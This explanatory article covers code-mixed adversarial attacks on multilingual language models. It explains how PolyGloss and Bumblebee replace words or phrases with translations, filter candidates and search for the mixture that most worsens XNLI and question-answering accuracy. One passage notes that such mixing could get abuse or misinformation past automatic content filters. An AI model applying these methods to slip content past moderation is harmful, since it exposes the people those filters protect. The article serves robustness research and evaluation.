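# Code-mixed adversarial examples from bilingual dictionaries and word alignment: attacking cross-lingual inference and question-answering models

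## What the attacks do, and which models and tests they concern

A code-mixed adversarial example is a sentence in two or more languages written to make a language model fail. An attacker replaces some words or phrases in an ordinary test sentence with their equivalents in other languages, and keeps the version that most worsens the model's answer. Researchers use these sentences to test whether a model that handles many languages separately can also handle them mixed in one sentence. The central work on the subject is *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, by Tan and Joty (2021).

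In one of Tan and Joty's examples, a speaker says in English that "two or three aircraft arrive in a week" and that he didn't know where they were flying to. The second sentence of the pair reads "There are never any aircraft arriving." XLM-R, a multilingual model, correctly classified the pair as a contradiction. Tan and Joty's program then replaced the opening of the first sentence ("Well it got to where") with three words of Russian and one of Swahili, and replaced "There are never any" in the second with the Chinese 从来没有, roughly "there have never been". The rest, including "two or three aircraft", stayed in English. XLM-R now classified the first sentence as entailing the second, though a reader who knows all four languages should still see the contradiction.

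Bumblebee builds code-mixed examples from whole phrases in aligned translations, while PolyGloss uses single words from bilingual dictionaries. Bumblebee's attack reduced the accuracy of the largest model Tan and Joty tested from about 80 per cent to about 8 per cent.

### The two tasks

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which makes the pair neutral. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) includes simple examples. The pair "You don't have to stay there" and "You can leave" is an entailment. A Russian pair is a contradiction because the speakers have been doing something for 85 years according to the premise but have only just started according to the hypothesis. In a neutral German pair, the premise is about a district that was the poorest during the Depression,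 and the hypothesis is about how long the Depression lasted. The hypothesis may well be true, but the premise gives no grounds for it.

The other task is extractive question answering, in which a system receives a question and a paragraph and must answer with one continuous stretch of the paragraph. The standard English dataset is SQuAD, which draws on Wikipedia and has about 100,000 triples of paragraph, question and answer, according to *The Impact of Cross-Lingual Adjustment of Contextual Word Representations on Zero-Shot Transfer* (2022).

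### Multilingual encoders and cross-lingual transfer

Tan and Joty attacked four multilingual encoders: mBERT (172 million parameters), Unicoder (270 million), and the base (270 million) and large (550 million) versions of XLM-R, short for XLM-RoBERTa. An encoder turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small output layer turns the vectors into an answer, such as a probability for each of the three inference labels.

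All of the models were pretrained on unlabelled text in more than a hundred languages. The main pretraining task is masked language modelling, in which the model learns to predict words that have been hidden from the text. mBERT was trained on Wikipedia, while XLM-R and Unicoder were trained on CommonCrawl, a collection of web pages about ten times as large.

After pretraining, researchers fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task, usually in English only. Tan and Joty used 392,702 English inference pairs from the MNLI collection and 87,599 English questions from SQuAD. The model can then often do the same task in other languages, such as Hindi or Greek. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and it is "zero-shot" when the model has seen no labelled examples in the target language.

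Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, call cross-lingual transfer surprising because the pretraining objective contains no term that links one language to another. The common explanation at the time was that fragments of text shared by many languages, such as numbers and web addresses, act as anchors that draw the languages into one space. Artetxe and his co-authors tested this by training a model on a single language, freezing everything except its word vectors, and learning new word vectors for a second language. The resulting model was competitive with mBERT on standard tests, even though the two languages shared no vocabulary and were not trained jointly.

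Transfer is also uneven across languages. In the published scores that Artetxe and colleagues reproduce, mBERT labels 81.4 per cent of English inference pairs correctly but only 58.3 per cent of Urdu ones. These scores measure performance on each language separately, not on sentences that mix two languages.

### XNLI and XQuAD

XNLI, the test collection behind the aircraft example, began in English. Conneau and colleagues sampled 250 sentences from each of ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents and a novel, and asked crowd workers to write three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label. Four other workers relabelled every pair, and the majority vote became the official label. Professional translators then translated the 7,500 pairs into French, Spanish, German, Greek, Bulgarian, Russian, Turkish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Thai, Chinese, Hindi, Swahili and Urdu.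 Including English, XNLI has 112,500 pairs in fifteen languages. Each language has 2,490 pairs for tuning and 5,010 for testing. The three labels are equally frequent, so random guessing scores about 33 per cent.

The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so that the context of one would not affect the translation of the other, and Conneau and colleagues copied the labels from the English examples. This assumes that translation preserves the logical relation between the two sentences. They found a Chinese pair in which it had not, because the English "upright" had become "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing". To check how common such cases were, they had two bilingual annotators relabel 100 examples each in both English and French. The annotators recovered the official label for 85 per cent of the English examples and 83 per cent of the French ones. Translation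 therefore lowered agreement only slightly in this small sample, though about one label in seven was open to dispute even in the original English.

XNLI has kept its standing better than most tests of its period. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which presents a Burmese counterpart, still calls it a canonical benchmark.

XQuAD is the question-answering equivalent of XNLI. Artetxe and colleagues took 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from SQuAD and had professional translators translate them into ten languages. With English, XQuAD covers eleven languages, which are all of XNLI's languages except French, Bulgarian, Swahili and Urdu. Both datasets are parallel, meaning that every item exists in every language, so anyone who wants to mix languages already has a human translation of each test sentence.

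Each example, however, is in a single language. A Hindi pair in XNLI has a Hindi premise and a Hindi hypothesis. Conneau and colleagues noted that they could have combined languages, such as an Urdu premise with a Bulgarian hypothesis, to get more than 1.5 million combinations, but they did not pursue this. *MLQA* (2019), another question-answering test, does include questions in one language about passages in another, but it doesn't mix languages within a sentence. A model could therefore score well on all of these tests and still do badly on the mixed-language sentences that many multilingual people write.

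### Code-mixing

Code-mixing is the use of words or phrases from two or more languages within one sentence. Tan and Joty reserve "code-switching" for a change of language between sentences. Others, such as Mazumder and Anil (2026) in *A Two-Way Street*, treat the two terms as synonyms.

One of the real sentences that Tan and Joty reprint comes from a study of Hindi and English on Facebook: "and the party workers [will] come with me without virodh". "Virodh" is Hindi for "protest" or "objection". Linguists call English the matrix language here because it supplies the grammar, and Hindi the embedded language because it supplies the inserted word. In the attacks, the matrix language is the language of the original test sentence. Tan and Joty used English as the matrix language throughout the main experiments, partly because translation systems out of English were easy to get and partly because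 English is the matrix language in many communities that mix languages.

Their mixtures differ from the Facebook sentence in two ways. First, the attacks can draw on as many languages as the experimenter allows, whereas natural mixtures tend to draw on two because most people who code-mix are bilingual. The aircraft pair mixes English, Russian, Swahili and Chinese, and few people speak all four. Tan and Joty call this "extreme code-mixing". Second, the attacks mix only vocabulary. Salesforce AI Research, where both of them worked, explained in a blog post that real speakers also mix word forms and sentence structure, which the attacks leave out for simplicity.

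### What the attacker maximises

From one test sentence the attack can build many candidates, depending on which words it replaces and from which languages. Tan and Joty state the choice among them as a formula:

x′ = argmax L(y, M(x_c)), over all candidates x_c in X

Here X is the set of candidates built from the original example x, y is the correct label, and M(x_c) is the output of the model M for a candidate x_c. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The argmax is the candidate with the largest loss, which is used as the adversarial example x′.

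For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 on the original pair, for a loss of about 0.11. One mixture lowers the probability to 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, and another lowers it to 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. The attacker chooses the second mixture because its loss is higher. With three labels, any probability below one third guarantees a wrong answer, because some other label must then have a higher probability. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so the attack does not aim for a particular wrong answer. In the aircraft example the model answered "entailment", but "neutral" would also have counted as a success.

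This formula assumes that the attacker knows the correct label y, which is needed to compute the loss. Benchmark data come with these labels. The formula also assumes that the attacker can see the model's probabilities. Both attacks are black-box attacks, which means that they need neither the model's weights nor its gradients (the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the loss). However, they do need the probabilities. This is called score access, and it gives the attacker more information than label-only access, which reveals only the predicted label. The extra information helps during the search. If one mixture leaves the probability of "contradiction" at 0.95 and another leaves it at 0.51, an attacker with scores knows that the second is close to success, while an attacker with only labels sees "contradiction" both times.

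### Where the attacks came from

Attacks that replace words were already common in English. In Tan and Joty's account, the early ones used the model's gradients to find a word whose replacement would change the answer. They worked, but the new word often changed the sentence's meaning. If that also changes the correct answer, a model that changes its answer has made no mistake, and the experiment makes it look more brittle than it is. Later attackers therefore restricted the replacements. Some allowed only words with nearby vectors, and others used a language model to propose words that fitted the context. In 2020 Tan and Joty, with two co-authors, changed only the inflection of words and kept their part of speech. Translating a word is another restricted replacement, which in principle keeps the meaning but completely changes the form. That would be an unfair test of an English-only model,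 but a multilingual model is supposed to handle both words. Tan and Joty believed their two attacks were the first multilingual adversarial attacks.

The main motive for the attacks was a shortage of test data. Collecting real mixed sentences and having people label them is expensive, and the number of possible language combinations adds to the expense. With English as the matrix language and the other fourteen XNLI languages to draw on, there are 16,383 different sets of embedded languages. A program that mixes existing test sentences can cover any of these sets and keep the original labels. Mazumder and Anil (2026) still describe code-mixed data as scarce, and give this as a core reason why current models handle mixed input poorly. Labelling is hard even when the sentences exist. Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, report persistent disagreement among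 annotators in the early inference datasets made from mixed conversations.

Tan and Joty hoped that accuracy under attack could stand in for the missing data by giving a lower bound on accuracy for ordinary code-mixed text. They reasoned that a model should do at least as well on ordinary mixtures of English and Hindi as on the worst ones a search can find. They cite an earlier result in which a system that was robust to altered inflections also did better on dialect text. Strictly, the bound holds only for sentences among the search's candidates, and only if the search finds the worst of them. A speaker who mixes grammar as well as vocabulary produces sentences outside that set, and for those the bound is only a reasonable expectation.

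The other motive was security. Someone who wants to get abuse or misinformation past an automatic filter could mix languages until the filter fails, while multilingual readers still understand the message. The first of the two assumptions, that the attacker knows the correct label, would hold because the attacker wrote the post. The second, that the attacker can see the model's probabilities, is less certain because a filter may only block or publish a post. Tan and Joty also saw the opposite danger, that models trained to resist mixing could help censors understand people who mix languages to avoid them. They did not test a content filter, so the results on inference and question answering are only indirect evidence that the attacks would work on one.

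## Finding replacement words in a bilingual dictionary and keeping the right sense

PolyGloss replaces one word at a time, so it needs translations of each English word in a test sentence. Bilingual dictionaries supply these, but a good dictionary covers several meanings of a word, and a sentence normally uses only one. If the attack puts the French word for a financial bank into a sentence about a riverbank, the correct answer may change. Qin, Ni and colleagues (2020) picked any listed translation at random in *CoSDA-ML*, but they were mixing languages in training data and accepted some wrong words. In an attack, an error caused by a translation with the wrong sense may be counted as a failure of the model.

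### From an English word to a list of candidates

The program first obtains a translation of the whole test example in every embedded language. It then goes through the English words in order and collects each word's equivalents from all the bilingual dictionaries, so a single word may have candidates in French, Greek, Thai and several other languages. A translation filter discards any candidate that does not appear in the translation into its language. The program substitutes each remaining candidate for the English word in a new version of the sentence and records the target model's loss on that version. A beam search selects which versions to carry forward to the next word.

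For the filter, Tan and Joty used professional translations where they exist, as they do for the XNLI languages, and publicly available machine translation models for other languages. They looked words up in ready-made dictionaries, which is faster than running a translation system on each word as it comes up. PolyGloss took under half an hour on eight graphics processors to attack the XNLI test set with 31 languages.

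One resulting sentence is "Rockefeller έδωσε to السرطان forschung". The English was evidently "Rockefeller gave to cancer research", with "gave" now in Greek, "cancer" in Arabic and "research" in German. Inserted words generally keep their own script, because many languages have no standard spelling in Latin letters and an unfamiliar spelling would add a difficulty besides the mixing.

### What the MUSE dictionaries contain

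The code that Tan and Joty released for *Adversarial Polyglots* (2021) builds its word list from MUSE, a collection of 110 bilingual dictionaries. Conneau, Lample and colleagues created these dictionaries for *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) to test whether a program could learn to translate words from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. They considered existing dictionaries unsuitable because those made with online tools such as Google Translate ignored multiple meanings, and those extracted from translation systems were noisy or came from small collections. They used an internal translation tool to make dictionaries of up to 100,000 word pairs each, which were meant to handle words with several meanings.

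Nobody corrected the output by hand, and later evaluations found many problems with it. Church (2025), in *Comparable Corpora*, counted 113,286 pairs in the English–French dictionary. In 73,471 of them, or about 65 per cent, the French and English words are identical. An attacker gains nothing by replacing a word with itself, which leaves about 40,000 useful pairs.

Names account for some of the identical pairs. For *Lost in Evaluation* (2019), Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard had fluent speakers of German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi label the part of speech of every entry in MUSE's test dictionaries. These are the subsets of about 1,500 words that researchers use for scoring. About a quarter of the entries were proper nouns, and only about an eighth were verbs. PolyGloss uses all five languages.

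Some entries are not words. *Aligning Word Vectors on Low-Resource Languages with Wiktionary* (Izbicki, 2022) lists the last ten entries of the Thai test dictionary. Six of the ten "Thai" words are in Latin letters, and one of them, "getparent", is a fragment of JavaScript code.

The dictionaries also lack many correct translations. Church found that the French entries for "bank" are only "banque" and "banques", which both mean the financial institution, not the side of a river. "Duty" has "devoir" (an obligation) but not "droit" (a tax), and "land" has "terre" but not "pays" (a country). The dictionaries do cover both senses of some other ambiguous words. "Drug" has both "drogue" and "médicament", and "sentence" has both "peine", which a judge imposes, and "phrase", which a writer composes.

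Kementchedjhieva and colleagues estimated how often such gaps matter by checking two translation programs against the Bulgarian test dictionary. For 125 English words, the dictionary contained the first program's translation but not the second's. In 54 per cent of these cases, the second program's translation was a valid inflected form that the dictionary lacked. In another 19 per cent, the dictionary lacked a synonym or a whole sense. For "bench", for instance, it has "пейка" but not its synonym "скамейка". Nearly three quarters of the second program's apparent mistakes were therefore due to gaps in the dictionary.

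Inflected forms are the largest gap in the dictionaries. According to *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* (2019), the French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese test dictionaries contain on average 53 per cent of the possible forms of their nouns, 37 per cent for adjectives and only 3 per cent for verbs. They list most words in only one form. The full dictionaries are much larger and may contain more forms, but they came from the same automatic process.

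Coverage of ordinary text also varies by language. *Bilingual Dictionary Based Neural Machine Translation without Using Parallel Sentences* (2020) reports that the English–Russian dictionary covered 89 per cent of an English corpus, the English–French one 70 per cent and the English–Chinese one 47 per cent. The English texts differed between the three pairs, which may explain part of the spread. An attacker with only the English–Chinese dictionary would still probably find no replacement for a large share of the words in a sentence.

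A cleaner dictionary might not improve the attack. Izbicki compiled an alternative to MUSE from Wiktionary, which volunteers write and edit. He trained word-translation programs on each dictionary and tested them on Wiktionary entries, and MUSE gave the better result in 22 of 45 languages. He suggested that this was because MUSE is sometimes much larger (36,891 training pairs for Slovak, against 5,396 from Wiktionary) and because Wiktionary mostly lists words in their basic form. PolyGloss needs the forms that occur in sentences, so it might lose more candidates with Wiktionary than with MUSE.

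Wrong dictionary entries matter less for PolyGloss than missing ones. The filter discards a wrong entry such as "getparent" because a Thai translation of a test sentence will almost never contain it. But the filter can only remove candidates, so it can't add a correct translation that the dictionary lacks.

### Why a translation can replace a sense tagger

The standard tool for choosing between meanings is a sense tagger, a program that labels each word in a sentence with one sense from a fixed inventory such as WordNet. Taggers learn from hand-labelled text, and Tan and Joty would have needed a tagger and an inventory for every language they used, but many languages have neither. The translation filter needs only a translation system, because translating "bank" into French as either "banque" or "rive" already involves choosing a sense.

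The idea of using a translation to identify a word's sense is much older than multilingual encoders. As Church recounts, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that machine translation was impossible because he saw no way for a machine to choose between the senses of words like "bank". In 1992 Gale and colleagues used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to label the senses of English words by their French translations. "Banque" marked the money sense of "bank" and "banc" the river sense. They then discarded the French and used the labelled English to train and test programs that choose between senses. PolyGloss also uses the translation to identify the sense, but it keeps the foreign word and puts it into the sentence.

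Take the sentence "She sat on the bank of the river", and suppose that the dictionary gives both "banque" and "rive" for "bank". Without the filter, PolyGloss has two French candidates:

- She sat on the banque of the river.
- She sat on the rive of the river.

The French translation is "Elle était assise sur la rive de la rivière". It contains "rive" but not "banque", so the filter keeps "rive" and removes "banque". The actual MUSE dictionary, however, lists only "banque" and "banques" for "bank", so the filter removes both and leaves no French candidate. Without the filter, an attack could only replace "bank" with a word that has the wrong sense.

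Church also points out where translations fail as sense labels. "Interest" can refer to money or to affection or curiosity, but its French equivalent has the same range of senses, so the French word does not show which one the speaker meant. This is a serious drawback for building a sense tagger, but it does little harm to PolyGloss. If both languages use one word for both senses, the replacement is as ambiguous as the original, and the context resolves it in the same way. PolyGloss has to separate senses only where the embedded language has different words for them, and in those cases the translation shows which sense was meant.

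An inventory of senses would not have been a safe alternative either. Church quotes a French extension of WordNet that gives both "banque" and "rive" as equivalents for the first sense of "bank", although no single sense of the English word could have both. Even a perfect tagger that relied on this list would have allowed the wrong word.

### Good words lost and bad words kept

The filter compares words rather than meanings, so it can keep bad candidates or discard good ones. It discards good ones when the translator's choice differs from the dictionary's. For example, a French translator could have written "Elle était assise sur la berge de la rivière", since "berge" also means the bank of a river. The filter would then discard "rive", which is a valid replacement. XNLI's translators also worked on premises and hypotheses separately. If the premise were translated with "rive" and the hypothesis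 with "berge", the same English word would have different candidates in the two sentences.

Inflection causes the same kind of loss. If the dictionary gives only the masculine "vieux" for "old", it won't match the feminine "vieille" in the translation of a sentence about an old woman, so "old" stays in English. One advantage of the requirement is that any word that passes is in a form a translator used in that sentence. But the MUSE test dictionaries contain so few verb forms that the filter probably removes many verbs that have the right sense.

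These losses weaken the attack but don't make it unfair. Wrong words that pass the filter are a bigger problem, because they can change the correct answer. The filter checks whether a candidate occurs somewhere in the translation, but not which English word it translates. For example, the French translation of "She sat on the bank of the river and thought about her money in the bank" contains both "rive" (riverbank) and "banque" (financial institution). Both words pass the filter for each occurrence of "bank", so PolyGloss may replace the first "bank" with "banque". Tan and Joty judged this case rare, since most of their examples are single sentences and one sentence seldom uses a word in two senses.

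Their defence doesn't cover every such accident, because the unwanted match may come from a different English word. "There is a bench outside the bank" becomes "Il y a un banc devant la banque" in French. If the dictionary gave both "banc" and "banque" for "bank", as the parliamentary records would suggest, "banc" would pass the filter because it appears in the French sentence as the translation of "bench". The attack could then produce "There is a bench outside the banc", which means "There is a bench outside the bench". The rarity of double meanings gives no protection here, because "bank" has only one sense in the original sentence. MUSE lacks this pair, but the program has no general safeguard against the error.

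A word that is correct in the translation can also be wrong in the English sentence around it. One of Tan and Joty's sample sentences begins "He vardı yedi hermanas and no brothers", apparently from "He had seven sisters and no brothers". "Vardı" is Turkish for "there was" or "there were". Turkish expresses possession this way, so a correct translation would contain the word, but after the English "he" it no longer works as a verb of possession. The next word, "yedi", means "seven" but can also mean "ate", so this replacement introduces an ambiguity. A charitable reader who knows Turkish, Spanish and English could probably still work out the meaning.

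The filter depends on the quality of the translation. If a machine translator translates the "bank" of a river as a financial bank, the filter keeps "banque" and removes "rive".

### The filtering experiment

Tan and Joty measured the effect of the filter on two versions of XNLI. XNLI-13 has all the XNLI languages except Swahili and Urdu, for which they lacked suitable dictionaries. English is the matrix language, so PolyGloss has twelve embedded languages. XNLI-31 brings that total to thirty by adding eighteen languages: Afrikaans, Albanian, Catalan, Czech, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Filipino, Finnish, Hebrew, Hungarian, Indonesian, Italian, Macedonian, Romanian, Slovak, Swedish and Ukrainian. No professional translations of XNLI existed in these eighteen languages, so Tan and Joty translated the English test set by machine.

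They attacked all four encoders with the narrowest setting of the search. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | XNLI-13, clean | XNLI-13, unfiltered attack | XNLI-13, filtered attack | XNLI-31, clean | XNLI-31, filtered attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 81.10 | 6.06 | 28.28 | 80.60 | 8.76 |
| XLM-R base | 75.42 | 2.17 | 12.27 | 74.75 | 3.57 |
| mBERT | 67.54 | 2.15 | 9.24 | 66.56 | 3.11 |
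| Unicoder | 74.98 | 1.99 | 11.33 | 74.28 | 3.73 |

Every model scores below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing under every version of the attack, although XLM-R large is only about five points below it in the filtered attack on XNLI-13. Scores can fall below chance because the attacker searches for errors and needs only one successful mixture per example. On XNLI-13 the filter raises every model's score, with the largest gain, 22 percentage points, for XLM-R large. Even so, the filtered attack removes 65 per cent of that model's clean accuracy and 84 to 86 per cent of the others'. The average attack success rate across the four models is 80 per cent with the filter and, calculated from the same scores, 96 per cent without it. On XNLI-31 the filtered attack reaches 94 per cent.

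The clean scores are averages over all the languages in each test set, while the attacks start from the English sentences. The models usually do best in English (mBERT's published English score is 81.4 per cent, against an average of 67.54 here), so the drop from their scores on the original English sentences is probably larger than these success rates suggest.

### Fewer candidates or fewer wrong senses?

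There are two possible reasons why the filter weakens the attack. The unfiltered attack may have relied on wrong senses that changed the meaning of the sentence, in which case its very low scores are partly an artefact. Or the filter may leave the attacker with too few words to try. Tan and Joty favoured the second explanation. The filter reduces the choice to about one candidate per language, and many English words have no dictionary entry.

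Tan and Joty used XNLI-31 to test whether having fewer valid candidates explained the gap between the filtered and unfiltered attacks on XNLI-13. They reasoned that if it did not, adding languages should make little difference to the filtered attack. With the added languages, the accuracy of XLM-R large under that attack fell from 28.28 to 8.76 per cent, a relative drop of 69 per cent. The other three models had relative drops of between 66 and 71 per cent. Tan and Joty concluded that the reduced number of candidates was the likely reason for the gap.

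The experiment shows that more candidates make the filtered attack stronger. With thirty embedded languages, it is nearly as damaging as the unfiltered attack with twelve, so an attacker can do very well without deliberately allowing wrong senses. But wrong senses may still have contributed substantially to the unfiltered result. If half of the 22-point gap for XLM-R large came from wrong senses and half from the loss of valid words, adding eighteen languages would still have lowered accuracy under the filtered attack, and the outcome would have looked much the same.

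The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because removing a wrong sense also removes a candidate. The MUSE dictionaries give the authors' explanation some support. Their French words for "good" include "bon", "bonne" and "bonnes", three forms of one adjective, and a translation of a short sentence will usually contain no more than one of them, so the filter removes words with the right meaning. MUSE also lacks many of the competing senses that a fuller dictionary would offer. But both of its French entries for "bank" are wrong for a river, and "drug" and "sentence" each give the unfiltered attack a real chance to pick the wrong sense. These examples can't show how common each case is in the XNLI sentences. Even rare errors matter, because the search looks for the most damaging version of each sentence, and replacements that change the meaning are likely to be among the most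 damaging.

PolyGloss checks its candidates against professional translations on XNLI-13, but against machine translations for the eighteen added languages, where a mistranslation can let through a word with the wrong sense. Tan and Joty wrote that human translations come closer to guaranteeing that each word keeps its meaning. Going from 13 to 31 languages therefore changes the reliability of the candidates as well as their number. It also changes the mix of scripts, since fifteen of the eighteen added languages use the Latin alphabet.

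The clean scores suggest that the machine translations were fairly good. If the XNLI-31 figure is a simple average over languages, XLM-R large must have scored about 80.2 per cent on the eighteen machine-translated languages, compared with 81.1 per cent on the original thirteen. Translations that often garbled whole sentences would have lowered the score more. The scores are much weaker evidence that single words were translated well, since a model may label a pair correctly despite one mistranslated word, which is the kind of word the attack would select.

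Two further runs would separate these effects. The first would leave the filter off on XNLI-13 but discard candidates at random until each word had as many as the filter leaves it. If accuracy for XLM-R large then rose to about 28 per cent, the number of candidates alone would explain the gap. If it stayed well below that, wrong senses would explain part of the gap. The second run would keep the twelve embedded languages of XNLI-13 but filter with machine translations instead of professional ones, to measure the effect of translation quality.

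Until someone does this, the filtered XNLI-13 scores are the safest PolyGloss figures to use because they rely on human translations, though they are higher than the others. They still don't measure precisely how well the models handle word-level mixing, because the method's errors bias the scores in opposite directions. Wrong words that pass the filter make the models look weaker, while valid words missing from the dictionary or missed because of an inflection make them look stronger.

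## Taking replacement phrases from aligned translations

The MUSE dictionaries have no French word for the bank of a river, but a French translation of "She sat on the bank of the river" contains one. PolyGloss uses the translation only to reject dictionary words. Tan and Joty's other attack, Bumblebee, takes its replacements from the translation itself and needs no dictionary. It uses word alignment to identify which French words correspond to which English ones.

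Tan and Joty also wanted more natural sentences. People who mix languages borrow phrases more often than single words, but PolyGloss can only replace words one by one. In one Bumblebee example, the hypothesis "We didn't know where the people were traveling to" became "We didn't know where les gens allaient". The French is a complete clause, and its one verb, "allaient", replaces "were traveling to". PolyGloss would probably not have found it, since MUSE's French test dictionary has so few verb forms. With the premise unchanged ("We didn't know where they were going"), XLM-R's answer changed from entailment to neutral.

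### From a translation to a list of candidates

Bumblebee starts with the same translations into the embedded languages that PolyGloss uses for its filter. Some were made by professional translators, and the rest come from OPUS-MT, a collection of free translation models. Bumblebee aligns each translation with the English sentence and extracts pairs of matching phrases. The foreign half of each pair becomes a candidate for replacing the English half. Bumblebee does this once per sentence, before the search tries any candidates on the target model.

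Tan and Joty's illustration starts from a sentence that was evidently close to "I don't know what I'm supposed to use it for". They align it with an Indonesian and a Chinese translation, extract candidates from both, and arrive at this mixture:

我不知道 what aku supposed to use it for.

The opening is Chinese for "I don't know", copied from the translation as one phrase. "Aku" is an informal Indonesian word for "I". The English "am" is missing, presumably because the Indonesian sentence has no word for it.

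### How SimAlign links words

Traditional word-alignment programs are trained on large collections of translated sentences, which many languages lack. Tan and Joty used a newer program, *SimAlign* (Jalili Sabet, Dufter and colleagues, 2020), which needs no translated text for training. It compares the vectors that a multilingual encoder such as mBERT already produces for words in different languages.

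These vectors depend on context, so "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about money. If the encoder represents different languages in a common space, a word and its translation should have similar vectors. SimAlign passes both sentences through the encoder and computes a similarity matrix S. Each entry S_ij is the cosine similarity between the vectors of English word i and foreign word j, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Jalili Sabet and colleagues used vectors from the eighth of the encoder's twelve layers, which gave the best alignments. Tan and Joty used XLM-R base as the encoder.

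SimAlign has three methods for choosing links from this matrix:

- Argmax links two words only if each is the other's most similar word. S_ij must be the largest value in both its row and its column.
- Itermax runs Argmax repeatedly, normally twice. Before each new round, it sets a similarity to 0 if both words already have links, multiplies it by a discount α if only one of them has a link, and leaves it unchanged if neither has. The usual α is 0.9.
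- Match allows each word at most one link. Among the sets of links to which no further link can be added, it picks the one with the highest total similarity.

The three methods can disagree even on a tiny example. Take two English words and two foreign words with these invented similarities:

| | Foreign word 1 | Foreign word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English word 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| English word 2 | 0.85 | 0.3 |

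Argmax links only English word 1 and foreign word 1, because each is the other's closest match. English word 2 is also most similar to foreign word 1, and foreign word 2 is most similar to English word 1, but both stay unlinked because English word 1 and foreign word 1 are more similar to each other.

Match compares two complete sets of links. The straight pairing (first with first, second with second) has a total similarity of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, while the crossed pairing has 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65. Match therefore picks the crossed links, which leave out the pair with the highest similarity, 0.9.

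Itermax begins with the single Argmax link, then sets that pair's similarity of 0.9 to 0 because both words are now linked. It lowers the 0.8 to 0.72 and the 0.85 to 0.765, because each pair has one linked word, and leaves the 0.3 unchanged. In the second round, 0.72 and 0.765 are each the largest value in their row and column, so Itermax adds both crossed links, for a total of three. A third round would add nothing, because every word is now linked and all the similarities would be 0.

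### Why Tan and Joty preferred Match

Jalili Sabet and colleagues recommended Itermax for most language pairs, and Match for finding as many of the correct links as possible. Tan and Joty chose Match for the attack after inspecting the output of both methods. They found that Itermax produced more candidates but noisier alignments, while Match was more conservative.

The published tests of SimAlign point the other way. Jalili Sabet and colleagues compared the program's links with links that people had drawn by hand. Precision is the share of the program's links that the annotators accepted, and recall is the share of the annotators' definite links that the program found. With mBERT as the encoder and whole words as the units, the results were:

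| Language aligned with English | Itermax precision | Itermax recall | Match precision | Match recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Czech | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Hindi | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

When the program aligned whole words, Match was less precise than Itermax in all three languages and had better recall only in Hindi. When it aligned fragments of words, Match equalled or slightly exceeded Itermax's recall in all three, but its precision was seven or eight points lower. With XLM-R as the encoder, Match had a lower F1 score (which combines precision and recall) in each of the six languages tested.

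"Conservative" is a strange description of these results. The Hindi annotators marked only definite links, so the relative number of links each method proposed can be calculated from its precision and recall. Match proposed roughly a quarter more links than Itermax, probably because Match has to link every word of the shorter sentence, even a word with no real counterpart.

"The" often has no counterpart in the other language. Chinese has no articles, and Tan and Joty found that the aligner often linked "the" to 的, which marks possession. Turkish has no definite article either, and in another of their examples, "The girl that can help me" became "olan girl that can help me". "Olan" is a participle that means roughly "who is". SimAlign has an optional setting that removes a link when a word isn't particularly similar to any word in the other sentence. This setting would remove only some of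 these errors, since it raised Match's precision for German from 0.78 to just 0.80.

The two accounts may be compatible. Jalili Sabet and colleagues scored links between words, while Tan and Joty looked at the candidate phrases produced from the links, and a method that draws fewer links can produce more phrases. Tan and Joty also worked with a different set of languages. But they gave no measurements for their comparison, so their choice of Match rests only on inspection. Anyone who repeats the attack should probably try both methods.

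Alignment quality may depend more on the language than on the method. Tan and Joty saw better alignments between languages with similar word order, such as English and French, than between English and Chinese. Jalili Sabet and colleagues didn't test Chinese, but with Match and XLM-R their F1 score was 0.88 for French and 0.60 for Hindi. Part of this gap comes from the test data. The French annotators marked 13,400 links as possible in addition to 4,038 definite ones, and the program loses no precision for proposing a possible link. The Hindi test data had no links marked as possible, and only 90 sentences.

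### From linked words to phrases

Links between single words are not enough to replace "I don't know" with 我不知道. For this step Tan and Joty followed phrase-based machine translation, an older kind of translation system that stored pairs of phrases and assembled new sentences from them. They refer to Philipp Koehn's 2010 textbook on the subject. In the standard method, a run of English words and a run of foreign words form a pair if they meet two conditions:

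1. At least one link joins the two runs.
2. No word in either run has a link to a word outside the other run.

In the Chinese opening, 我 means "I", 不 means "not" and 知道 means "know". Suppose the aligner links "I" to 我, "don't" to 不 and "know" to 知道. The method then extracts six pairs:

| English | Chinese |
|---|---|
| I | 我 |
| don't | 不 |
| know | 知道 |
| I don't | 我不 |
| don't know | 不知道 |
| I don't know | 我不知道 |

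A sentence of n words linked one to one and in the same order gives n(n + 1)/2 phrase pairs, unless the program limits phrase length. A ten-word sentence would give 55 pairs for each language, whereas filtered PolyGloss would have about ten at most.

Differences in word order reduce the number of phrase pairs. A Chinese translation might continue 我应该用它做什么, word for word "I should use it do what", with 什么 ("what") at the end. The English run "what I'm" then has no Chinese partner, because any Chinese run that contains both 我 ("I") and 什么 also contains the words for "supposed", "use" and "it". "I'm supposed to use it" does have a partner, 我应该用它, because its words stay together in both languages.

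When a word has no link, the standard method extracts neighbouring phrases both with and without it. If "am" has no link in the Indonesian alignment, "I am" and "aku" form a valid pair, which would explain why "am" disappeared from the mixture. Unlinked words could also explain Tan and Joty's impression of Itermax. In the Hindi test, Itermax produced fewer links than Match, so it probably left more words unlinked, which would give more candidates and looser ones.

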